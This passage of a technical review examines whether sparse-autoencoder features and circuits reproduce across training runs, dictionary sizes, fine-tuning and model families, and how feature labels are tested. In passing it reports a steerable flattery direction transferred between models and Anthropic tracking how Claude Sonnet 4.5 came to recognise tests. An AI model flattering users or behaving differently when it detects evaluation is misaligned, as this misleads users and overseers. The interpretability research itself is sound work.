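Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. Most researchers count two features as the same if their similarity is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to a right angle. In 512 dimensions, the average similarity between random directions, ignoring sign, is about 0.035, according to Jedryszek and Crook's *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026).

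There are two common ways to choose the pairs. Nearest matching pairs each feature in one dictionary with the most similar feature in the other, even if that feature is already paired. One-to-one matching uses every feature once and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity.

As a toy example, suppose one run finds the directions a₁ = (1, 0, 0), a₂ = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and a₃ = (0, 0, 1), and another finds b₁ = (0.96, 0.28, 0), b₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8) and b₃ = (0, 1, 0). Their cosine similarities are:

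| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| a₃ | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |

Under nearest matching, a₁ and a₂ both pair with b₁, a₃ pairs with b₂, and all three features count as found again. One-to-one matching can use b₁ only once. The matching with the highest total similarity (0.96 + 0.60 + 0.80 = 2.36) pairs a₂ with b₃. Their similarity of 0.60 is below the threshold, so only two features count as found again.

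### How many features come back

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a strict form of one-to-one matching. They matched features once by decoder directions and once by encoder weights, which determine what activates each feature. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

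Paulo and Belrose's largest dictionary had 131,000 features, for one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B. Two runs with different seeds had only about 30% of their features in common. Two runs with a dictionary of 32,768 features on a much smaller model, Pythia 160M, had 42% in common. They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. About 35% of the features in a typical dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

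The overlap also depended on the type of SAE. Most of those tested were TopK SAEs, in which the encoder keeps the $k$ largest entries in its list and sets the rest to zero, instead of using a sparsity penalty. TopK dictionaries overlapped less than those from SAEs with a penalty, even at the same sparsity. Overlap increased with longer training but fell as $k$ rose and as the dictionaries grew. The fall with dictionary size counts against the hope that larger dictionaries will settle on one true list of features.

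Some features without a counterpart still had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865 out of 1 in a test of how well a language model could use it to predict where the feature was active. The matching paired it with a feature in the other run that responded to characters embedded in longer words, often in foreign languages. Features that reappeared in more runs had better labels on average, but a single run still misses some interpretable features that another run finds.

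### Stable and unstable features

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each individual feature comes back. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Each SAE had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once. The team took one SAE as a reference and looked for each of its features in the other 95, using nearest matching on the decoder directions. The share of runs in which a feature turns up is an estimate of its reappearance probability:

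$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_j \cos\big(e_i, e_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big]$$

Here $e_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ in the reference SAE, $e_j^{(k)}$ is the direction of feature $j$ in the $k$-th other SAE, and $N$ is 95. The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For example, a feature with a match in 57 of the 95 other SAEs has an estimated probability of 0.6.

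The mean was about 0.75. The team calls a feature stable if its probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. About half of the features were stable and just under a tenth were unstable. Roughly 40% fell between the two cut-offs, so the division is less clean than the two distinct regimes Gerasimov and colleagues describe.

To compare how much stable and unstable features matter, the team switched off randomly chosen features from each group and measured how well the SAE still rebuilt the activations. Stable features are active on 0.44% of tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads), and unstable ones on 0.18%. The team therefore switched off four unstable features for every stable one, which more than made up for the difference. Switching off the unstable features barely affected the reconstruction, but switching off a quarter as many stable ones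 damaged it much more. The pattern was the same when the team put the altered reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how well the model predicted the next token.

The labels for stable and unstable features also differed. Among features whose labels passed a quality check, 39% of the labels for unstable features contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable ones. A typical unstable feature responded to words that begin with "Tor". The word "phrase" appeared in 32% of the labels for stable features and 4% for unstable ones. A typical stable feature responded to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. GPT-5 told the two groups apart with 88% accuracy from the labels alone.

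As the training data grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. SAEs trained on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights had few stable features, even though many of their features received plausible labels.

### Why the figures differ so much

A mean reappearance probability of 0.75 means that, on average, 75% of one dictionary's features turn up in another. This figure is not directly comparable with the 30% from Llama, because the Llama dictionary was eight times as large and described a different kind of activation in a much larger network. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder weights to match, while Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder directions.

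The choice between nearest and one-to-one matching probably explains little of the gap, since both teams tried the alternative and got almost the same result. The encoder requirement can make a large difference. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Jedryszek and Crook found that 48% of features had a close decoder match in another run, but fewer than 2% also met the encoder requirement.

In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) report that matched features in TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M have an average similarity of 0.80, which is different from the share of features that match. Similarity ranges from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most frequent. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs among the most consistent types, but Paulo and Belrose, as well as Gerasimov and colleagues, found them less stable than SAEs with a penalty. The results may differ because Song and colleagues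 tried many settings for each type and kept the most consistent one. Their SAEs with a penalty also had many rarely active features, which lowered the average similarity for that type.

Most of these figures probably overstate how consistently SAEs find the same features. Paulo and Belrose gave every run the same data in the same order, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, and they point out that this makes the runs easier to match. Two laboratories that study the same protein grow their own crystals and collect their own data, so their agreement is much stronger evidence.

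In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data instead. They trained SAEs on 5 million and 50 million activations from Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model, and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Under a strict test like Paulo and Belrose's, the SAE trained on 5 million activations shared 2% of its features with the reference, and the one trained on 50 million shared 29%. Both rebuilt the activations nearly as well as the reference, so developers who judge an SAE by its reconstruction error could easily miss that its features are not reproducible.

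### Larger dictionaries have different features

Researchers also have to choose how many features a dictionary should have. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) studied this choice using eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 features, on one layer of GPT-2. They asked whether any size gives a canonical set of features, meaning a set that is unique, complete and made up of features that cannot be broken down further.

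The first method was to move features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some of these features improved the reconstruction, so they must have contained information that the smaller dictionary lacked. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 features had a feature for the phrase "make sure", and the dictionary with 768 had no similar feature. Other features made the reconstruction worse, because the smaller dictionary already represented the same thing and the combined dictionary counted it twice. These features worked only when they replaced their counterparts in the smaller dictionary.

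In some of the replacements, one broad feature split into several narrower ones. In an earlier study by other researchers, a feature for text in base64 (a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters) split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded text.

Features can also merge. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two features. A dictionary with nine features can have one for every combination, so a blue square activates only one. Training rewards using fewer active features, so it favours the nine combinations even if the network itself treats colour and shape separately. The larger dictionary then no longer shows that blue squares and blue circles share a colour.

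Leask and colleagues looked for merging in practice by training another SAE on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. This "meta-SAE" described each direction as a sum of about four more basic ones, drawn from a set of 2,304. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, German, space and astronomy, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. Given only the parts' labels, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts resembled the features of ordinary SAEs of a similar size, but they accounted for only 55% of the variation among the directions.

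Biologists also disagree about how finely to divide protein structures into folds, so their counts of folds differ. But they group the structures after determining the positions of the atoms, so regrouping them doesn't change any PDB entry. The size of an SAE, however, determines the entries themselves.

### Concepts that need several dimensions

A feature is a single direction, but some concepts need more than one. In the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the days of the week form a loop, with neighbouring days close together. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) that such curved shapes are common in language models and may explain much of the instability.

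For example, suppose a concept's values are spread evenly around a circle. SAE features can be added but not subtracted, so an SAE needs at least three directions to reach every point on the circle, and three directions 120 degrees apart are enough. If another run finds the same three directions rotated by 60 degrees, they describe the circle equally well. But each of them is 60 degrees from the nearest direction in the first run, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.5. By the 0.7 rule, the two runs have no features in common, even though they describe the same circle.

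An SAE could represent a curved shape with a small fixed group of features that work together, or divide it up so that each feature covers one stretch. In Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues found a mixture of the two that they call dilution, in which many overlapping features represent the same shape. For the concept of years, some features responded to the last digit and others to the decade. Many such arrangements can describe one shape, so different runs may produce different but equally valid sets of features. *PhysSAE* (2026) gives the same explanation for its finding that, in networks trained to solve physics equations, matched features from different SAE runs had a mean similarity of only about 0.35.

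Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of the same effect in GPT-2. The directions of the unstable features occupied a smaller part of the space, or subspace, than those of the stable features. Individual unstable features changed between runs, but their subspace stayed roughly the same. The main directions of the unstable features in one run accounted well for the unstable features in the others.

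The team then tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowding many features into a small subspace is enough to make them unstable.

The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker. By the team's measure, the unstable features still filled roughly 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, and any two regions that large would overlap considerably by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not shown every unstable feature arises this way.

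### Making dictionaries more stable

The easiest way to get a more stable dictionary is to use a different type of SAE, but this usually involves a trade-off. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on the same layer of GPT-2. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature. "Variation explained" is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

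| SAE type | Features active at once | Variation explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The more stable types captured less of what was in the activations. The team avoided this trade-off by pooling features across runs. It collected the features of several TopK SAEs, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear. It then briefly trained a new SAE, starting from these features, on about 2 million tokens. The new SAE rebuilt the activations about as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. Its labels scored slightly higher (0.850 against 0.818), but it did slightly worse on two tests that involve removing the features for a particular concept.

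Pooling requires several training runs, though a modest number was enough. The brief training at the end made some features less reproducible again. The team takes this as a sign that directions that vary between runs can still be useful for reconstruction and are not just noise.

Jedryszek and Crook tried a remedy that takes less compute, a small penalty on the SAE's weights. On Pythia 70M, it raised the share of features that passed the strict test across three seeds from under 2% to about 35%. But this share counts only the features that still worked after training, and the penalty had disabled about 90% of the dictionary. In the setting for which they give both totals, the number of working features fell from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of shared features therefore rose from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller improvement than the increase in their share. They suspect that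 an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would learn much the same thing, but they did not test this.

### One description among many, or a stable core?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that researchers should treat a dictionary as one useful way of dividing up a network's activations, not as a list of the features the network really uses. Song and colleagues, however, argue that better methods can produce consistent features and that the field should make consistency a priority.

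They support this with a theorem. Suppose that every activation is an exact sum of at most $k$ features, and that no two such sums are equal. With enough suitable examples, any two dictionaries that fit the data perfectly must then be identical, apart from the order and scale of their features. Real SAEs are far from meeting these conditions. They never fit the data perfectly, and for a dictionary like the one on GPT-2, with 16,384 features and 64 active at once, the theorem assumes more than 10<sup>300</sup> examples.

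The dictionary also has to be the right size. In one of Song and colleagues' tests on artificial data, there were 80 true features and the SAE had room for 160. The learned features had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true ones, but features from two runs had an average similarity of only 0.77 to each other, because each run could fill the extra places differently. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so researchers can't choose the matching size in advance.

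Lim and colleagues provide better evidence for a stable core. They checked whether stable features from Pythia 70M were active on the same tokens as their counterparts in other runs. The typical correlation between counterparts was 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the next most similar feature. The runs had therefore recovered the same individual features, not just features in the same region.

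Lim and colleagues could also predict from a single run which features would reappear. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their method ranked the stable one higher about 87% of the time. The best single predictor was whether a feature had close neighbours in its own dictionary. Crowded features reappeared more often than isolated ones, though the researchers had expected the opposite. Anyone who publishes a dictionary could use a method like this to mark the features likely to be reproducible, without training dozens of SAEs.

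A stable core of features does seem to recur across seeds, at least for a given type and size of SAE, and in GPT-2 it accounts for most of the reconstruction. But a feature that recurs across seeds may disappear when the dictionary size changes. It may also be wrong in the same way every time. Chang's faulty program would have produced a mirror image however often his group ran it, and if merging "blue" with "square" lowers an SAE's loss, the same merged feature may appear in every run.

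How much this instability matters depends on what an automated interpreter has to learn. An interpreter that must list a network's features needs training examples with one right answer, which current dictionaries do not provide. If it only has to describe the directions it is given, an unstable feature can still be a valid example, as long as its label is correct.

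## Do features and circuits carry over from one model to the next?

An automated interpreter could explain networks outside its catalogue only if separately trained networks have something in common, as the universality hypothesis claims.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) notes that universality can range from formal equivalence between parts of two networks to a shared general idea. A concept such as "city names" could carry over from one network to another, and so could the direction that encodes it and the circuit that uses it. Two networks can share a concept but encode it differently, and even if they encode it similarly, they may use it in different circuits.

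Directions are hard to compare across networks. Suppose one network represents "city" as (1, 0) and "food" as (0, 1), while another uses (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The two "city" directions have a cosine similarity of 0. But rotating both of the first network's directions by 90 degrees gives those of the second, so the networks arrange the two concepts in the same way. Researchers therefore usually learn a mapping between two networks before comparing their directions. Structural biologists don't need this step, because every PDB entry gives distances in the same units.

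### Checkpoints of one training run

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied the Pythia models, which each come with 154 checkpoints (copies of the network's weights saved during training). They used four simple tasks, including the "Mary and John" sentences and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. At each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when they disrupted everything outside it.

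The components in these circuits kept changing. In the 160-million-parameter model, one attention head began copying the correct name to the output after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. The model did not get worse at the task, because other heads took over.

To see whether the algorithm had changed too, the team first worked out the finished model's algorithm, which had much the same three steps as the original "Mary and John" circuit. They then scored each step at earlier checkpoints by dividing the effect of disabling the heads responsible for it by the effect of disabling every head that could have contributed to it. Once the circuit had formed, the scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer, and they did not shift dramatically.

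The algorithm therefore persisted even though the heads carrying it out changed. A labelled circuit that lists particular heads can go out of date before training ends, even if its description of their roles remains correct.

### Base models and their fine-tuned versions

Developers usually make a chat model by training a base model to predict text and then fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested whether feature dictionaries still work after fine-tuning. They trained SAEs with 65,536 features on three layers of six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, then applied the SAEs unchanged to the chat versions.

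The share of variation that the SAEs left unexplained rose by about 5% when the text changed from ordinary training text to chats. It rose by another 2% to 3% when the chat model replaced the base model. Most of the increase therefore came from the change in text. SAEs trained directly on the chat models did about 9% better. They had only a quarter as much training data, so the real gap may be larger.

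The directions remained useful, but they were often active on different tokens. The team examined the tokens on which the base and chat versions had clearly different activations, roughly one in seven. Each SAE activated 100 features per token, and on these tokens the two versions shared about 18 to 67 of them. In Gemma 2 2B, the team also listed the 64 features most associated with harmful requests in each version, and only five appeared on both lists.

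Fine-tuning can therefore make a feature's label wrong even if its direction is still good for reconstruction. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* applies a public dictionary for Gemma 3 1B to copies of the model fine-tuned on four tasks, and treats any shift in the features as a change in the model. This is a reasonable way to detect a change, but the old labels may not describe it correctly.

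SAE transfer failed outright between the base and chat versions of the first Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed an unusual amount during fine-tuning.

### The same design trained again

A developer can also retrain the same design from new random starting weights. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, compared five separately trained copies of the smallest GPT-2. For each neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in another copy whose activity correlated with it best over 5 million tokens. They then subtracted the best correlation they could get after randomly mixing the second copy's neurons together, and called a neuron universal if the excess was above 0.5. For example, a neuron whose best match is 0.8, compared with 0.2 for the mixed version, has an excess of 0.6 and counts as universal.

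Nandan and colleagues report that only 4.7% of neurons were universal a quarter of the way through training, and 5.7% were at three quarters. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. Disabling the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially. They also report that disabling all the other neurons, about 95% of the total, changed the predictions little, which is surprising and needs checking. Many features could still be universal despite the low share of universal neurons, because one neuron often takes part in several features.

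Attention heads show a similar mixture of regularity and variation. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) studied heads that attend to the previous token, in nine runs each of four Pythia sizes. These heads emerged in every size after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, and somewhat earlier in the larger models. Their positions in the network varied much more than their timing. Heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so head 3 in one run need not correspond to head 3 in another.

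Trott therefore distinguishes five ways two circuits can be "the same". Their components can have the same function, sit at similar depths, develop at the same stage of training, relate to other components in the same way, or occupy the same region of the space of possible weights. A catalogue entry that lists only the heads in a circuit leaves out most of this information.

### Larger and smaller models in one family

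Tigges and colleagues also found that Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters used broadly the same algorithm for the "Mary and John" task, though the smallest did not use one type of attention head that the others used. Larger models tended to use more components for the same task. The researchers caution that they studied only one model family and that harder tasks might allow a greater variety of algorithms.

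Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tested whether directions carry over between sizes. They learned a translation, or stitch, from the activations $h_A$ of a small model to the activations $h_B$ of a larger one:

$$h_B \approx h_A P + b$$

Here $P$ is a table of learned weights and $b$ is a list of offsets. The researchers also trained a second stitch in the other direction. Together, the two stitches turn an SAE for the small model into one for the large model without further training.

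One test of a stitch is to start processing a text in one model and finish in the other. Researchers usually measure the result by its loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. The smallest GPT-2 had a loss of 3.07, and the next size up had a loss of 2.77. A hybrid that began as the smaller model and ended as the larger one had a loss of 3.08, almost the same as the smaller model's. The hybrid of Gemma 2 2B and 9B had a loss of 3.28, which was worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36).

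The transferred SAEs were better than chance but clearly worse than SAEs trained on the larger model. This is partly because activations have 2,304 dimensions in Gemma 2 2B and 3,584 in the 9B model, so features translated from the smaller model can cover at most 2,304 of the larger model's dimensions. The team also translated directions that make Gemma answer in a particular language, and these worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

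In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) matched features that were active on the same tokens in two models, then measured how similarly the directions of the matched features were arranged. For the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the similarity was 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. A second measure, based on the distances between features, gave only 0.195, though this was also far above chance.

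These scores describe only the best-matched part of each dictionary. The team discarded pairs that mostly responded to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no top token in common, and features that several others had matched, which typically left about 20% of the pairs. The result is good evidence for a shared core of features, but much weaker evidence that whole dictionaries correspond.

### Models from different families

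*What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models that write computer code, points out that the features in two models' dictionaries are not automatically matched to each other. One solution is a crosscoder, a type of SAE that learns a single dictionary for both models and gives each feature a direction in each model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) used crosscoders to compare a base model with its chat version. Other researchers have since applied them to models with different designs.

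The lengths of the two directions indicate which model uses a feature:

$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^A \rVert}{\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert}$$

If feature $i$ has a direction of length 3 in model A and length 1 in model B, $R_i$ is 0.75, so it belongs mainly to A. A value near 0.5 means both models use it about equally.

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. It counts features with a value between 0.3 and 0.7 as shared. By this rule, about 82% of features were shared (18,940, against 910 specific to the mixture-of-experts model and 3,226 specific to the ordinary one). But crosscoders are biased towards shared features, because one feature that helps to reconstruct both models' activations reduces the error twice. The paper concludes that standard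 crosscoders overestimate how much two models share when their activations differ substantially.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, countered this bias by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. Comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, they found a feature in Qwen's part for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it made Qwen produce propaganda about Tiananmen Square, while suppressing it led to more truthful answers. Llama's part had a feature for American exceptionalism. When they compared two other models, they found a feature they had not been looking for in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text.

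Reserving space has the opposite bias, since the crosscoder fills the space whether or not the models differ. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the features in the reserved parts did not reflect meaningful differences in behaviour. They also stress that such a feature is exclusive only as a direction. Llama can represent the concept of alignment with the Chinese Communist Party without having a direction that works like Qwen's.

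In another test, they took a direction that makes Llama flatter its users and used the shared features to translate it into Qwen, which then produced very similar flattery. No single feature closely resembled this direction, so the crosscoder had learned more than a list of matching features.

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious test so far. It trained one dictionary for four models of about a billion parameters each, Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but each numbered feature is meant to represent the same thing in all four. The models divide text into tokens differently, so the team matched activations at points where all four had processed the same text. For half of the training, activations from all four models jointly determined which features were active. For the other half, activations from one randomly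 chosen model determined this, so that the dictionary would later work with a single model.

The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variation in the activations on average, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs. When the team fed Llama's feature activations into Gemma's decoder, it explained 78.6% of the variation in Gemma's activations, compared with 82.5% using Gemma's own features.

A single set of labels scored about as well as labels written for separate SAEs, but only among the features whose labels passed a clarity test. The training also rewarded the models for using the features in the same way, which accounts for some of the agreement. It did not directly reward features for having the same meaning across models, so the label result is more interesting than the agreement in how the models use the features.

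In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) built a common activation space for five models from different families, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. They trained detectors for nine properties of text, such as toxicity and sentiment, on four of the models. They then connected the fifth, OLMo 2, by learning only a translation into the common space. The detectors averaged 0.959 on OLMo 2 and 0.966 on the original four, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team could also pass translated activations to an explainer trained for another model.

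But the team had screened the models beforehand. It translated each candidate's activations into those of Llama 3.2 3B and checked how often the translation matched the right text out of 4,096. Every candidate scored either at least 90% or at most 5%, and the team kept only the high scorers. The low scorers may still represent the same concepts, but this simple kind of translation did not recover them. Anyone who claims that directions carry over between families has to account for these failures.

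### The best case for universality

Neural networks have no equivalent of the physics that folds every protein, but developers train most language models to predict the next token in similar text. If some ways of representing that text work much better than others, different models may learn the same ones.

The best-known version of this idea is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which predicts that models represent things more similarly as they grow and learn from more data. Lan and colleagues cite evidence that representations in vision and language models became more alike with more parameters and better training methods. If the trend continues, a catalogue made from today's models could be more useful for future ones than the differences between today's small models suggest. But Ognev and colleagues note that the extent of the convergence is disputed, and they do not rely on it.

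The induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns, is the strongest candidate for a universal circuit. If "Tigges" followed "Curt" earlier in a text, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Tigges" after the next "Curt". Researchers have found induction heads in language models of many sizes, and these heads develop at similar points in training.

Induction heads also appear in models that were never trained on human language. Protein language models learn to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences, which often contain repeated segments. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) examined how two of these models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, use one copy of a segment to fill in a gap in the other. Both models were right at least about 99% of the time when the copies were identical, and about 79% of the time when the copies differed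 by mutations.

The team found a similar mechanism in both models. In the early layers, some attention heads attend to positions at fixed distances along the sequence, and some neurons respond to particular amino acids or to groups of chemically similar ones. In the middle layers, induction heads find the matching position in the other copy and copy its amino acid. Later neurons then adjust the prediction. The circuit consistently included 149 of 1,152 attention heads in ESM-3 and 102 of 648 in ESM-C.

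The one important difference was that ESM-3 also used neurons that respond to amino acids associated with local shapes, including those that tend to break up a helix, while ESM-C had no such neurons for this task. This is probably because ESM-3 learned from protein structures and functions as well as sequences. An interpreter that had learned only from ESM-C's circuit would have had no example of these neurons.

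The claim that models share concepts has the broadest support, because the same subjects keep appearing in dictionaries from different models. Directions often carry over too, but they must be translated first, and this doesn't work between every pair of models. A circuit's general algorithm can carry over even when its specific components don't, though the evidence comes from simple tasks. Training examples for an interpreter should therefore describe what components do and how they interact, rather than where they are.

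All of these comparisons also involve fairly similar networks. The language models are transformers, the design behind most current language models, and they learned from overlapping kinds of text. The similarities found between them may not extend to models with a very different design, which Leo Gao expects future systems to have.

### Public dictionaries and the strongest models

As of December 2026, the strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Their developers do not release the weights, so outside researchers cannot train SAEs on them. The studies above use open models with 14 million to 20 billion parameters, and Gemma Scope 2 covers models only up to 27 billion. The best open models are only months behind the leading ones, so outsiders could catalogue much stronger models than these, though it would cost more.

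Developers can study their own models. Jiralerspong and Bricken mention that Anthropic did this for its October 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, comparing internal representations over the course of training to track how the model came to recognise tests. But a private comparison adds nothing to a public archive. Leading models are also replaced quickly, and by November 2026 Anthropic had moved on to Fable 5.2. The PDB kept adding to one collection for fifty years, while a dictionary for a leading model may describe an outdated system within a year.

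Old dictionaries could still help if their features carry over to much larger models, but nobody has shown this across anything close to the full difference in size. The largest increase in the stitching experiments was from 2 billion parameters to 9 billion, and even then the hybrid model performed worse than either original.

### Making a new catalogue for each model

One could reply that this matters little, because researchers can make a new catalogue for each model. For features, this is plausible because training SAEs takes far less computation than training the model. Galichin and colleagues trained each SAE on 2 billion tokens, and an SAE of the size they used has about 300 million weights for Gemma 2 2B. The model has about 2.6 billion weights, and Google trained it on about 2 trillion tokens. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number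 of tokens, so the model needed more than 8,000 times as much as the SAE. Training SAEs for all 26 layers would take well under 1% of the computation used to train the model, even including the computation needed to run the model and collect activations.

Those 26 dictionaries would have about 1.7 million features in total, all of which a language model would have to label.

Reusing earlier work further reduces the effort needed for a new model. Chen and colleagues started training the SAE for a larger Pythia model from a translated version of the smaller model's SAE. They reached high accuracy with 30% to 50% less computation than training from scratch, even counting the computation for the stitch. Kim and colleagues needed only about 10,000 matched activations to connect a new model to their common space with nearly full performance. Ognev and colleagues can attach a new model to their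 dictionary while keeping the features and labels fixed, so nobody has to write the labels again.

A fixed dictionary, though, cannot add a feature that none of the earlier models had, and could miss something like the copyright feature in GPT-OSS-20B. Safety researchers often most want to know what is new in a model, so they would still need to train some features from scratch.

The reply is much weaker for circuits. Tigges and colleagues left the two largest Pythia models, with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, out of their circuit search because the search needed too much computation, even for four simple tasks. Once the components are found, someone must also work out what each one does. The team had a head start on the "Mary and John" algorithm because other researchers had already described it in GPT-2.

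If new feature catalogues take little work to make, an interpreter trained on old ones is also less useful. AlphaFold could replace months of laboratory work on a single protein, but existing software already labels features, so a trained interpreter would be worthwhile mainly if its explanations were more accurate. It could save far more work on circuits, but circuits also have the fewest training examples.

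## What can show that a feature label or a circuit is wrong?

A trained interpreter would need to give more accurate explanations than existing software, so researchers need a way to measure accuracy. They have complete access to a network and can repeat any experiment on it exactly, which no protein laboratory can do.

Interpretability researchers have no agreed answer to compare an explanation with. They can record exactly when a feature labelled "city names" is active, but no instrument measures what the feature stands for. They therefore have to test labels and circuits indirectly, by working out what should happen if the label or circuit is right and checking whether it does.

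### Predicting when a feature is active

If a feature's label is right, someone who knows only the label should be able to predict where the feature is active. In practice, a language model makes these predictions. In simulation scoring, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023, the model uses the label to estimate the feature's activation on each token of a passage. The score is the correlation between the estimated and real activations.

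Suppose a feature labelled "city names" has activations of 0, 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2 on the words "We flew to Paris on Monday". A language model given the label estimates the activations as 0, 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation between the estimated and actual activations is 0.97, where the maximum is 1. The label doesn't account for the weak response to "Monday", but this barely lowers the correlation.

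Simulation takes a lot of computation, so many researchers use detection scoring instead. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a typical version. GPT-4o-mini wrote each label from up to 15 passages. A separate copy of the model was then given the label and 100 passages, 50 that activated the feature and 50 random ones that did not, and had to identify which were which. If it classifies 46 of the active passages and 47 of the inactive ones correctly, the label scores 0.93. In a variant called fuzzing, certain words in the passages are highlighted, and the model judges whether those words are the ones that activate the feature.

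A label that is too broad can easily score well on this test when the inactive passages are chosen at random. Suppose a feature responds only to French cities but is labelled "city names". All 50 active passages mention a French city, so the judge classifies them correctly. Perhaps two of the 50 random passages mention London or Tokyo, and the judge gets only those two wrong. The label scores 0.98, although it is wrong about most of the world's cities. Inactive passages about other cities would expose the mistake, but someone has to think to include them.

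### Changing a feature and watching the output

Detection scores show where a feature is active, but not whether the network uses it. Researchers test that by changing the feature and seeing what happens to the output.

Korznikov and colleagues used RAVEL, a benchmark that tests whether an edit changes one fact and leaves related facts alone. The test replaces some of the feature values in the model's activation for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", then lets the model continue the text. A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The score is the average of how often edits change the country and how often they leave the language alone.

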